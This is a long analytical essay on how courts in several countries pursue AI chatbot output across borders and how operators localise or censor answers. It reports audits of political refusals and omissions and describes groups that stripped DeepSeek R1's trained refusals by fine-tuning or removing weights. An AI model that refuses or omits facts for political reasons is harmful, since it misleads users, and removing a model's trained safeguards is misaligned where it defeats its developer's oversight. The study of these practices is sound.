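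Google then obtained a ruling in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with Section 230. In 2018, a Canadian judge refused to change the order. American courts would not make Google remove the links, but American law still allowed Google to remove them. A company can therefore often obey a strict foreign order without breaking the law at home.

*Equustek* is weak authority for a worldwide ban on insults because it concerned commercial deception, and the judges thought few countries would see the order as a threat to free speech. A Turkish court could not say the same of a worldwide order against calling Turkey's president a crude name.

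In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church during a livestreamed service. Australia's eSafety Commissioner told X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, but people there could still see them through a virtual private network. A judge first ordered X to hide the posts from everyone and then, in May, refused to extend that order. Australian law required X to take all reasonable steps to remove the posts, and he did not consider it reasonable for one country to decide what people everywhere else could see. The Commissioner dropped the case the next month.

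Google asked the Munich court to limit its order to Germany. The court refused (paragraph 84), relying on the Brussels I Regulation, which gave it power over a cross-border dispute. Article 36(1) of the regulation requires the other member states to recognise the court's judgment. A person in Vienna or Dublin should therefore have the same protection from a repeated falsehood as a person in Munich.

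This reasoning supports an order for the EU but not a worldwide ban, because the regulation does not bind Japan or the United States and the court gave no other reason for extending the order. However, the order's wording contains no geographical limit. If Google showed the same overview to someone in Tokyo, the publishers could argue that it had broken the order, but Google would have the better argument because the court's reasons apply only within the EU.

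Recognition within the EU also has limits. In 2024 the Court of Justice considered a Spanish judgment ordering the French newspaper *Le Monde* to pay Real Madrid 300,000 euros for defamation. It held that French courts must refuse to enforce such a judgment if enforcement would manifestly violate press freedom. The Munich injunction involves no damages and no journalism, so Google would struggle to use this exception.

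A worldwide order is easier to justify for a false claim of fact than for an insult, because whether someone was convicted of a crime, for example, does not depend on the reader's country. But a court may treat a statement as false without establishing that it is. In Munich, Google lost on several statements because it could not prove them true, whereas most American courts would have expected the publishers to prove them false. A worldwide order based on the German rule would settle the matter for American readers using a burden of proof that most American courts would not apply.

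Changes in wording also matter, because a chatbot rarely repeats itself exactly. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited*, the judges allowed orders against equivalent comments, but only if the host would not have to assess the differences in wording itself. This limit protects a company that stores other people's posts from having to monitor everything. A company whose chatbot composed the accusation has a weaker claim to that protection. German courts also normally treat an injunction as covering any statement with the same essential meaning.

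### Will an American court enforce it?

The High Court of Australia warned in *Gutnick* that the value of a judgment may depend on whether the claimant can enforce it where the defendant has assets. The court referred to a dispute between Yahoo and two French groups, including the anti-racism league LICRA.

In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American website. Yahoo argued that it could not tell where its users were, but experts estimated that it could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses. Yahoo then asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The court did so in 2001, because enforcing it would violate the First Amendment.

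An American appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006, but no majority of the judges agreed on why. Some thought California had no power over the French groups, and others thought the dispute was premature because the groups had not tried to collect any money. This makes the case a less certain precedent than people often assume. By 2006 Yahoo had banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, although it denied that the French order was the reason.

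Congress clarified the law on foreign defamation judgments with the SPEECH Act in 2010, after wealthy claimants had been suing American authors in London, where the law favoured claimants more. The Act forbids American courts to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the claimant shows that the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or that an American court would also have found the defendant liable. The foreign court must also have had power over the defendant by American standards of fairness.

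A German judgment would probably fail the comparison of laws, because German courts can require the defendant to prove truth. The claimant would then have to show that an American court would have reached the same result. In 2013 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Canadian judgment against a Mississippi blogger who had attacked the owners of a Nova Scotia lodge. The blogger had not defended himself in Canada, and the owners had not proved that his statements were false and defamatory under Mississippi law. An AI company that ignores a foreign lawsuit might escape enforcement at home in the same way.

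The Act also bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment against an online service unless the judgment is consistent with Section 230. OpenAI or Google could therefore argue that Section 230 covers their chatbot's answer, even if the foreign court refused to consider that argument. Whether Section 230 covers such answers is unsettled.

The SPEECH Act applies only to final judgments for defamation and similar claims, so it does not cover the interim order from Munich, a GDPR fine or a conviction for Holocaust denial. Falling outside the Act does not make them enforceable, since American courts have long refused to collect criminal penalties for other countries, and the First Amendment would be a further obstacle.

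### Staff, bank accounts and customers

American law cannot prevent a German court from seizing money in Germany, so if Google broke the Munich order and the court fined it, Germany could collect the fine without help from a California court. In a 2011 case about German patent fines, the Court of Justice held that such fines are enforceable in other EU countries, which would include Ireland, where Google has its European headquarters.

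In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court forced X to comply with its orders without needing an American court to enforce them. X had refused to block certain accounts, and in August it closed its Brazilian office. The court then had internet providers block X nationwide, and froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by Elon Musk. It took 18.35 million reais from the two companies to cover X's fines. X returned in October after blocking the accounts, appointing a local representative and paying further fines.

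These methods work less well against a company with no office or money in the country. Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, received fines of 20 million euros each from Italy, Greece and France in 2022. Clearview insisted that European law did not apply to it, and the next year the French authority fined it another 5.2 million euros for ignoring the authority's order. A small American developer with a free chatbot and no European subsidiary could respond the same way. It would mainly risk losing access to European users or having its managers arrested when they travel.

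### The businessman and the president

The invented answer shows why the country most willing to hear a case is not always the one whose order will be most useful. In that example, an American company's chatbot told a user in Vienna, in German, that a Turkish businessman in Munich had been convicted of bribery, and it called the president of Turkey a crude name.

**Which court can hear the case?** The businessman's prospects in Germany depend on whom he sues. If the company runs its European service through an Irish subsidiary, as OpenAI does, he can sue the subsidiary in Munich for all the harm, arguing that his centre of interests is there. The subsidiary will reply that the answer never appeared on a public website and that its only reader was in Austria. If he sues the American parent, he needs a connection to Germany like the one the Hamburg court found. He lives in Germany and the answer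 was in German, but the reader's location counts against him. He would have a much stronger case if a friend in Munich asked the same question and got the same false reply.

An Austrian court can hear a claim against the Irish subsidiary for harm in Austria if the businessman has a reputation there. Under the Estonian company's case, that court probably could not order the company to stop making the statement. In Turkey, his nationality alone does not let him bring a civil claim, so he would have to show harm there, perhaps to his dealings with a Turkish supplier. American courts in the company's home state have power over it wherever the harm occurred, though they may decline the case if a German court would be clearly more convenient.

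The president could not use that rule in Germany or Austria, because his centre of interests is in Turkey. He has sued successfully in Germany before, when a Hamburg court banned most of Jan Böhmermann's poem about him in 2017, but that poem had a German author and a German television audience. He does not need a civil claim in Turkey, because prosecutors there could open a case even though nobody in Turkey saw the answer. Article 13 of the Turkish criminal code extends the offence of insulting the president to acts committed abroad, including by foreigners. Prosecutors would still have to find a person who intended the insult.

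**Whose law will the court apply?** The Munich court would probably apply German law at the businessman's request. Austria's general rule is to apply the law of the country where the defendant acted, unless the parties have a stronger connection with another country. It can be hard to tell where a chatbot's operator acted, because the company may have trained the model in California, run it on a server in Finland and written its safety rules in Dublin. An Austrian judge would have good reason to use the exception and choose German law, since the businessman and his main reputation are in Germany.

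Article 35 of Turkey's statute on private international law lets a person defamed online choose the law of the defendant's country. He can instead choose the law of the country where he lives or where the harm occurred, if the defendant could have known that harm would occur there. A Turkish criminal court would apply Turkish criminal law to the crude name. American judges might consider German or Austrian law for the bribery claim, but they would also have to respect the First Amendment. The crude name would be protected opinion under any American state's law.

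An injunction from a Munich court would also apply in Vienna through EU recognition, so it would protect the businessman where the false answer appeared. It would not clearly cover users in Istanbul, where he may have relatives and suppliers. A Turkish blocking order could stop people in Turkey from using the chatbot, but it would not affect the reader in Vienna.

An American court could in principle order a company based in the United States to change the answer for everyone, but it would be reluctant to, because the usual remedy in American law is damages rather than a ban on future speech. Damages might satisfy a businessman who has lost a contract, but they are less useful to someone who mainly wants the chatbot to stop calling him a criminal.

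Irish and Austrian courts would normally enforce a Munich judgment without re-examining the facts. To collect from the American parent company in the United States, the businessman would have to satisfy the SPEECH Act. His case would be stronger than most, because court records can show that he has no bribery conviction, and a private person in the United States usually has to prove only negligence. He would still have to prove that the company was negligent and overcome any defence under Section 230.

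A Turkish conviction over the crude name would have little effect in California. American courts would not enforce the penalty, and the United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is also a crime under American law. Austria and Germany punish some insults, but they would also have strong grounds to refuse Turkey's requests, because the European Court of Human Rights has found Turkey's special protection for its president incompatible with freedom of expression. An employee convicted in Turkey would mainly have to avoid travelling there.

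The businessman should therefore collect evidence that users in Germany get the same answer, then sue the Irish subsidiary in Munich. The president has the most leverage over what the company does in Turkey, where it may have customers it does not want to lose.

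## How can one model answer differently by country, and do models already do so?

An operator that wants to obey Turkey's insult law without changing what Americans read must make its chatbot behave differently in Turkey. The table lists six ways to do this, ordered by how deeply they affect the answer.

| Control | How the operator identifies the country | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
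| Withholding the product | Internet address, phone number or payment card | Nobody there gets an answer | Every customer in the country |
| Hiding a public post | The reader's apparent location | One post disappears for readers there | Staff to handle each order |
| Filtering replies by location | Internet address or account country | The software withholds or cuts some replies | Local legal advice and a check on every reply |
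| Country-specific system prompt | Internet address or account country | The instructions the model receives | Little to write, more to test |
| Local retrieval sources | Location or language of the search | The pages the model reads | A separate index or list of sources |
| Separately fine-tuned model | Location or account, which decides which model gets the question | The weights | Training and testing, repeated for each new model |

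### From withholding the product to retraining the model

An operator's bluntest option is to withhold its chatbot from a country entirely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate, so it must check a customer's ownership as well as its location. People can still reach these chatbots through a reseller or a virtual private network (VPN), but the operator can argue that it never offered them the service.

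Hiding a post, as X did with Grok's insults in July 2025, works only for answers that appear in public, and it does not change the model.

A location filter checks the draft reply against rules for the user's country. The simplest version is a list of forbidden words and names, which misses nicknames and blocks an accurate news report about someone's trial for using those words. A second AI model can judge context better, but because most replies are lawful, even a low error rate can block more lawful replies than unlawful ones. Suppose Turkish users receive 100,000 replies, of which 100 break Turkish law, and the filter catches all 100 but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It will block about 1,000 lawful replies, ten for every unlawful one.

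An operator can use a country-specific system prompt, which adds an instruction to every conversation that seems to come from a particular country. For Turkey, the instruction might be to avoid insulting the president. An engineer can write or withdraw it in minutes. But the model has to interpret the instruction, and it may ignore it or apply it too widely, perhaps by leaving out ordinary criticism of the president's economic policy. Soon after xAI gave Grok a short instruction about politically incorrect claims, Grok began praising Hitler.

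Local retrieval is less visible. The model and its instructions stay the same, but the search returns different pages in different countries. In December 2025, a Turkish court blocked 177 news reports on alleged stock market manipulation. If a search index for Turkey leaves those reports out, a chatbot that relies on it may omit the story even without instructions to avoid the subject. The user sees a fluent answer with real sources and has little reason to suspect that anything is missing. Local retrieval is an unreliable means of control, because the model may have learned the story in training or may find it on a foreign site.

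The most thorough way to control answers by country is to make a separate model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the answers the company wants there. Regional models can also have innocent purposes. In February 2025 the French company Mistral released Saba, which it trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia to handle Arabic and several Indian languages better. A company can save money by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and loading it only for users in one country. Either way, it must repeat its tests whenever it replaces the underlying model. Fine-tuning can also change more than the company intended, so a model trained not to insult one president may become more cautious in what it says about every president.

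### Travellers, VPNs and business customers

These controls fail if the operator gets the user's country wrong. A tourist from Munich who opens ChatGPT in an Istanbul hotel has a Turkish internet address, a German account and a German payment card. The internet address is probably the best guide to which insult law applies, but the tourist may then get different answers at the hotel and at home. A VPN can also make someone in Istanbul appear to be in Munich.

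Business customers unintentionally hide their users' locations from the model's developer. A deployer usually reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send questions to another's. If a shop with customers in Ankara runs its website from a server in Dublin, OpenAI sees a request from Dublin. The shop could pass on each customer's location, but it might not collect that information. When people run a downloaded copy of a model, its developer doesn't see their requests.

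Even perfect location data would not settle which law to follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the places that might count: where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, the deployer, the user or an affected person is. In the example of the businessman, the reader is in Vienna and the person harmed is in Munich, so a filter that applied German rules only to readers in Germany would not have blocked the false answer.

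### Why language is a poor guide to the law

The language of a question is an unreliable guide to the user's location, though a model can detect it even when the user connects through a VPN. German is spoken in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which have separate laws, and many Turkish speakers live in Germany. A rule that applied Turkish insult law to every question in Turkish would restrict people in Berlin to whom Turkish law does not normally apply.

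Models already use the language of a prompt to infer which country it concerns, according to a June 2026 audit. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", without naming a country. They put each prompt to seven models in English and Mandarin Chinese, under three system prompts, which gave 2,520 answers. Four of the models came from American companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer assumed, without seeing which model had written it.

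Without an added system prompt, the American models assumed Chinese rules in 42.9 per cent of their answers to questions in Chinese and 0.4 per cent of their answers to questions in English. For the Chinese models, the figures were 61.7 and 7.8 per cent. Many of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the system prompt required a single answer, the models became much less cautious in English, and 74.5 per cent of all answers to English questions assumed American rules. The direction was the same in every model. The annotation seems fairly reliable, since a second person who checked 150 answers agreed on 83 per cent of them.

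A Chinese student in Munich who asks in Mandarin what people can legally write about a politician could therefore get an answer about Chinese law. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is, or at least state which country its answer covers. That seems right for legal questions, though asking for a location before every answer would soon annoy users.

Wang and Suresh could not identify the cause. They mention training data, human feedback, the translations and hidden instructions from the companies as possibilities. Hidden instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers found the same pattern when they ran Llama and the two Qwen models on their own computers, where no company could add such instructions. No obvious law requires an American model to describe Chinese unemployment insurance to someone who writes in Chinese. The most likely cause is that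 Chinese-language texts about unemployment insurance mostly describe the system in China.

Training data can also spread the effects of one country's political restrictions to another. A 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel found that Western models avoided topics forbidden in China when questioned in Simplified Chinese, used in mainland China, but not in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer these models in mainland China and have no licence there to protect. A more plausible explanation is that the Chinese state controls much of the Chinese-language press, whose articles end up in the training data. Chinese law would then have influenced the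 answers without binding either company, and would affect Chinese speakers outside China as much as those inside it.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. The pilot is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme for which OpenAI planned a first phase of ten projects with individual countries or regions. OpenAI allows localisation to change ChatGPT's wording and tone, but not which facts it gives or how it balances them. If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected reply is supposed to state what type of information is missing and why. The same applies to information that OpenAI adds.

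Whether a Turkish order falls under this promise depends on what it covers. Avoiding a crude name for the president arguably changes only the tone, but leaving out allegations that an official's diploma was fake, which Turkish courts have also demanded, changes the substance. OpenAI could do that only under an exception in its 2025 specification, which says localisation must never override any principle above the "guideline" level "except as it relates to legal compliance".

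"No topic is off limits" is a guideline, the weakest of OpenAI's five levels of instruction. The specification's example is a question about Tiananmen Square, where both a refusal and a tourist-brochure description are violations. Read literally, the 2025 text would allow localisation to override this guideline even where no law required it. The principle of objectivity is one level higher and would still count against leaving out the massacre.

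The edition of October 2026 seems to keep these commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found no change to the "red line principles", which contain the localisation rule. He also noticed that the description of the highest-ranking rules now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new default on following relevant social norms, and new guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person wants. Deciding which laws are "applicable" and which norms are "relevant" requires choosing a country. A model that infers from earlier chats that a user lives in Istanbul could reasonably speak of Atatürk more respectfully without anyone at OpenAI having written a rule for Turkey.

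The promise about localisation covers products that OpenAI offers to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages deployers to follow it but does not require them to. In one example from the 2025 specification, a deployer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so even though the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could probably build a chatbot on OpenAI's model that defends government policy in the same way, within limits such as the ban on "eroding participation in civic processes". For ChatGPT, OpenAI has pledged not to use its system messages to compromise objectivity, which would rule out the easiest way of giving one country a slanted version.

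Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes even-handedness on contested political questions a default, and lets business customers adjust many defaults. Google says it designed Gemini to offer several perspectives on subjective topics such as politics. Both descriptions suggest a single worldwide standard. Mistral adapted a whole model, Saba, to suit a region's language and culture rather than to satisfy a censor. X made the clearest commitment to treat countries differently when it publicly announced in January 2026 that it would stop users from generating certain images of real people where this is illegal.

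### Obeying a law or adopting a view

Suppose three people in Ankara use the same chatbot. The first asks what the penalty is for insulting the president. A good answer depends on the country, but the company can provide it without taking a position on whether the law is fair. The second asks for a rude poem about the president, and the chatbot replies that it won't write one in Turkey because of Article 299, which makes insulting the president a crime. The company has restricted the chatbot's output without endorsing the restriction. The third asks whether the president has weakened the courts. If the chatbot tells users in Ankara that he has not, and users in Vienna that many judges think he has, it has adopted a local view.

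The first answer is ordinary accuracy. The second and third are both jurisdiction-specific value settings, which are deliberate differences by country in what a model will say or how it judges a contested matter. The third is more troubling because the user in Ankara cannot tell that anything is missing. Labeling omissions, as OpenAI has promised to do, would help distinguish the two. But in defamation cases, if a chatbot says it has left out information about a businessman for legal reasons, many readers will assume the worst about him.

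Some laws prescribe the view a company must present. Google Maps has long drawn certain disputed borders differently depending on the viewer's country, and a map cannot omit a border as easily as a chatbot can decline to write a poem. China's requirement that chatbots uphold core socialist values goes further, because a company cannot satisfy it just by avoiding a few words. A company that obeys such a law also gives its model the local view.

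### Two research proposals

Researchers have also asked how a model should handle disagreement, such as over whether insulting a president should be a crime. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims that people often group together as respecting diverse values.

A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers, so users in Ankara and Chicago would both read the arguments for protecting the presidency and for free speech. This resembles the defaults that OpenAI and Google describe, and it needs no location data. Someone must still decide what counts as reasonable. Most people would exclude Holocaust denial, but Turkish and American judges might disagree about whether a president's dignity can justify a prison sentence.

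A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone has chosen, such as that of a Turkish nationalist or an American civil libertarian. A user can ask for the nationalist's view, but an operator can use the same technique to select it based on the user's internet address, giving the user a national version they never asked for.

A distributional model reproduces the spread of opinion in a population. If 70 per cent of a country's adults want insults to be a crime, the model should give that answer in about 70 of 100 conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd as advice, because each user gets a single answer that depends on chance. Surveys are also least reliable where people can go to prison for an honest reply. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard fine-tuning may make models worse at matching a population's spread of opinion. Wang and Suresh cite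 research finding that models' default opinions are closest to those of people in the United States and parts of Western Europe, so a company that offers one version everywhere is still making a choice of values.

Legal alignment, the field that Kolt and colleagues survey, uses law to guide how AI systems should behave. One approach is to have systems comply with legal rules, even those that bind only humans. Another is to use methods of legal interpretation in situations that no instruction covers, and a third is to use legal concepts as a model for reliability and trust. Unlike regulation of companies, legal alignment aims to build the rules into the system itself. To handle several countries, a chatbot could consult an up-to-date database of each country's law while composing its answer and follow rules in its system prompt about which law applies. Wang and Suresh's results suggest that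 current models would often pick the wrong country unless told where the user was.

The main attraction of legal alignment is that public institutions would choose more of the rules, and private companies fewer. Kolt and colleagues base their argument on laws that come from legitimate processes in democratic societies, and they regard compliance as a minimum, not a complete ethics. The legitimacy condition is hard to apply to Article 299, Turkey's insult law, because Turkey's Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg disagree about it, and Turkey's constitution ranks human rights treaties above ordinary statutes. Following the criminal code would mean taking one side in a legal dispute, but following the Strasbourg court might get the chatbot's operator blocked. Legal alignment is more convincing for false accusations of crime, which nearly every legal system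 condemns in some form.

### Audits that compare developers

A developer's home country measurably affects how its model answers political questions. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from 2024 about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, or as many of these as the model supported. Each prompt was "Tell me about" and the person's name. Overall, only 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 answers were refusals.

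Refusals varied by model and by the country of the person asked about. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and refused most about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. When the researchers asked DeepSeek about the dissident Liu Xiaobo, it replied that it could not answer because its makers had created it to be "helpful and harmless". Gemini with its default safety filters refused most about people from the United States and other developed countries, so caution about domestic politics is not limited to authoritarian states.

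The form of a refusal can suggest its cause. Noels and colleagues treat error messages and identical stock replies as signs of a separate filter, and more varied refusals as signs of fine-tuning. The Russian models often gave stock replies, which suggests a decision by their companies, but a refusal alone cannot show whether a law, an official's phone call or commercial caution prompted it. Some of the varied refusals occurred only because the model did not know the person.

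A model can also answer but leave facts out. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out a crime or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models reported. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot. This evidence is weaker because the models agreed on some crime or its opponents for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, and most of the models used to set the standard were Western.

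In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (February 2026), Pan and Xu designed a better test of whether government pressure explains the refusals. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models: the Chinese models BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek, and versions of GPT and Llama. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused between 30 and 60 per cent of the time and the Western models between 0 and 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

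The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. If the Chinese models were merely weaker, or their makers served a different market, they should have done about as badly on those questions too. Pan and Xu conclude that such differences cannot fully explain the results. Chinese law is the most likely cause, partly because a company needs regulators' approval before launching a public chatbot, though companies may, to be safe, refuse more than the law requires.

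The figures may already be out of date. Pan and Xu compiled their questions in June 2023, and China's national standard now limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. Newer Chinese models may refuse fewer questions but leave more information out of their answers, as Wenxiaoyan did.

Political censorship can be mistaken for safety. *InfoOps Bench* (July 2026) measures whether 19 models comply with requests that could serve an influence campaign, so low compliance normally looks responsible. Chinese models complied less than most Western ones. The researchers therefore compared compliance on harmless claims with compliance on claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. Compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points on the critical claims for ten of the 19 models. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of the critical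 claims and 70 per cent of the harmless ones. Part of the apparent caution at two Chinese companies came from political censorship, some of which the benchmark attributes to filters outside the model.

None of this shows that an operator gives people in different countries different political answers. Noels and colleagues varied the language and the person asked about, and Wang and Suresh varied the language, but neither team compared answers to the same question asked from different places. Their methods would have missed a company filtering replies only for internet addresses in Turkey.

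### Hosted models and downloaded copies

When a model's weights are public, researchers can distinguish a filter on the company's servers from what the model has learned. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-studied case. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025 with 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, and 20 harmless ones for comparison. Some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". This message most likely comes from a filter that DeepSeek runs, which is not included when someone downloads the weights.

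Downloaded copies of DeepSeek's R1 still refuse questions on some sensitive topics. *R1dacted* (2025) calls refusals peculiar to one developer's model "local censorship" and looks for them using 30 ordinary questions on each sensitive topic, written by a language model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, summarises work showing that R1's refusals persist across languages and pass to smaller models trained on its output. A filter on DeepSeek's servers could not explain refusals by downloaded copies, so some of the restriction must be in the weights, whether DeepSeek put it there or it came from the training data.

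Refusals trained into a model can be removed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that trained R1 further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and others that found and removed the weights most closely associated with refusing. Both reported that the resulting models answered political questions and kept most of their ability to reason. Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed models such as GPT or Claude, so they usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or a filter.

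R1's political refusals can appear wherever the model is used, whereas a Turkish location filter would affect only users in Turkey. If a company in Vienna downloads R1 for its website, its Austrian readers may get refusals that Chinese law encouraged, although China has no authority over the website and Austria has no such rule. The company can retrain the model to remove the refusals if it notices them.

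## Does legal risk push companies towards national values or one cautious global rule?

The refusals in DeepSeek's R1 are built into its weights, so they apply wherever the model is run, but a company that runs its own chatbot can choose where a restriction applies. If a country makes it an offence to insult its president and the chatbot sometimes does so, the company can ignore the rule, apply it only to users in that country, apply it to everyone, or leave the country. Legal risk favours national settings only if applying the rule just to that country's users costs the company less than each of the other three options.

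### Four responses and what they cost

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative size matters. If the company ignores the rule, it expects to pay an average of 6 units in penalties, equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of paying a fine of 60. Leaving the country costs 20 in lost business. Applying the rule to everyone costs 9 because the chatbot becomes less useful everywhere. Even for users in Chicago, it refuses to write satire about this president, and probably some ordinary criticism too.

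A local filter costs 1 to build and run. It misses a tenth of the unlawful answers, partly because of VPNs, so the company still bears a tenth of the penalty, or 0.6. The total is 1.6, far less than any other option.

Now suppose the rule only requires the company to remove a false claim that a businessman was convicted of bribery. Nobody loses anything useful when the chatbot stops making that claim. Correcting it for all users costs perhaps 0.2, mostly in staff time, so the company has no reason to spend 1.6 on a filter that leaves the falsehood in place elsewhere.

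In the third case, a court orders the company to stop the insults worldwide and can enforce a penalty of 12. A local filter costs 1 but still lets the chatbot show insults abroad, which breaches the order, so the company would pay 13 in total. The global rule costs 9 and is now the cheapest option.

| Response | Insult rule, one country | False claim, one country | Insult rule, worldwide order |
|---|---|---|---|
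| Ignore it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Apply it locally | **1.6** | 1.6 | 13 |
| Apply it everywhere | 9 | **0.2** | **9** |
| Leave | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A company therefore does better to correct false facts globally and to follow insult rules through local settings, but an order that applies worldwide can reverse the second result if the penalty is large enough. If the penalty in the third case were still 6, the company would do better to ignore the order than to lose 9 by obeying it. A Turkish court can change what people in Chicago read only if the company would lose more by disobeying than by obeying, which depends on what it has in Turkey to lose.

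Operating in many countries can have a similar effect. Six local filters at 1.6 each would cost 9.6, while a single ban on crude insults to any head of state might still cost about 9. A large company can reuse its software to make each extra filter cheaper. A small developer would still need legal advice on all six countries, so it has more reason to choose one cautious rule.

The company rarely knows the model's numbers in advance, and no sum of money is equivalent to a manager's prison sentence. The model also leaves out the possibility that obeying one demand will lead to another, or that the government at home will punish the company for giving in abroad. It includes only the company's losses, not the loss to a user in Ankara who never learns of an allegation against an official.

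### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot would not write the name "David Mayer". It broke off with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that this happened even when someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The error message was identical for each name, which suggests a separate filter.

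The best evidence that legal risk changed a chatbot's answers comes from the case of Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted briber. According to The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, OpenAI first ignored his lawyers' letter and then sent an aggressive reply that relied on a small disclaimer on its website. Hood meanwhile took his story to the press. OpenAI then corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when someone asked about his past. Hood says these changes reduced the damages he could expect, which made it hard to justify spending tens of thousands of dollars on a trial. His account doesn't show whether the letter or the publicity did more to prompt the changes.

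Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after he threatened to sue. In a comment on Techdirt, the journalist Benj Edwards also dates the filter to April 2023, but he says it followed a settlement with Hood. That doesn't match Hood's explanation that he dropped the case because of the cost.

Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written publicly about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The block was apparently not limited to the EU, because *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, in the British newspaper The Independent, lists his name among those still blocked. If Techdirt is right, OpenAI responded to a European legal demand with a restriction that applied well beyond the people the GDPR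 protects.

The other cases are harder to explain. Turley, an American law professor, complained publicly in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. He told 404 Media that he had not sued and had never heard from OpenAI. Zittrain, another law professor, had made no known complaint. The *New York Times* cites work by both men in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but when 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there, ChatGPT responded normally. Nobody seems to know why Faber's name was on the list.

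OpenAI restored David Mayer's name within days. According to the AI Incident Database, the company first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, then said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name. Inquirer's *ChatGPT down worldwide, in time for Apple Intelligence upgrade* reports that OpenAI would not comment on whether a deletion request was involved.

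The episode partly fits the cost comparison, since OpenAI seems to have used a cheap, worldwide method to deal with false claims about individuals. But blocking a name also removes true information, including about other people with the same name, and that loss does OpenAI little harm. Techdirt accepts that such blocks may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, but doubts that they can work for long.

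### Other changes after complaints and orders

Google's AI Overviews also changed after the Munich publishers complained. *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by the law firm TCI Law, notes that the same searches later produced summaries without the disputed claims, and concludes that Google was apparently able to suppress them. Suppression is the most likely explanation, but overviews vary from one search to the next, and Google may have found new pages about the publishers. It isn't clear whether users outside Germany saw the same change.

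| Change | Pressure before it | Where it applied | Did legal pressure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's story about Hood and blocked his name | Legal notice and press campaign | Apparently everywhere | Very likely, together with publicity |
| OpenAI blocked Scorza's name | Apparently a GDPR request | Apparently beyond the EU | Likely |
| Google's overviews dropped the claims about the Munich publishers | Lawyers' complaint | Unclear outside Germany | Likely |
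| ChatGPT stopped telling the murder story about Holmen | Publicity and a GDPR complaint | Unclear | Doubtful; noyb credits web search |
| Aesthetify switched off its chatbot, then added a filter | Consumer association's warning letter | Its own website | Yes |
| X hid Grok's insults in Turkey | Court order | Turkey, though X deleted some posts outright | Yes |
| xAI withdrew Grok's instruction on politically incorrect claims | Criticism in many countries | Everywhere | Probably not the Turkish order |
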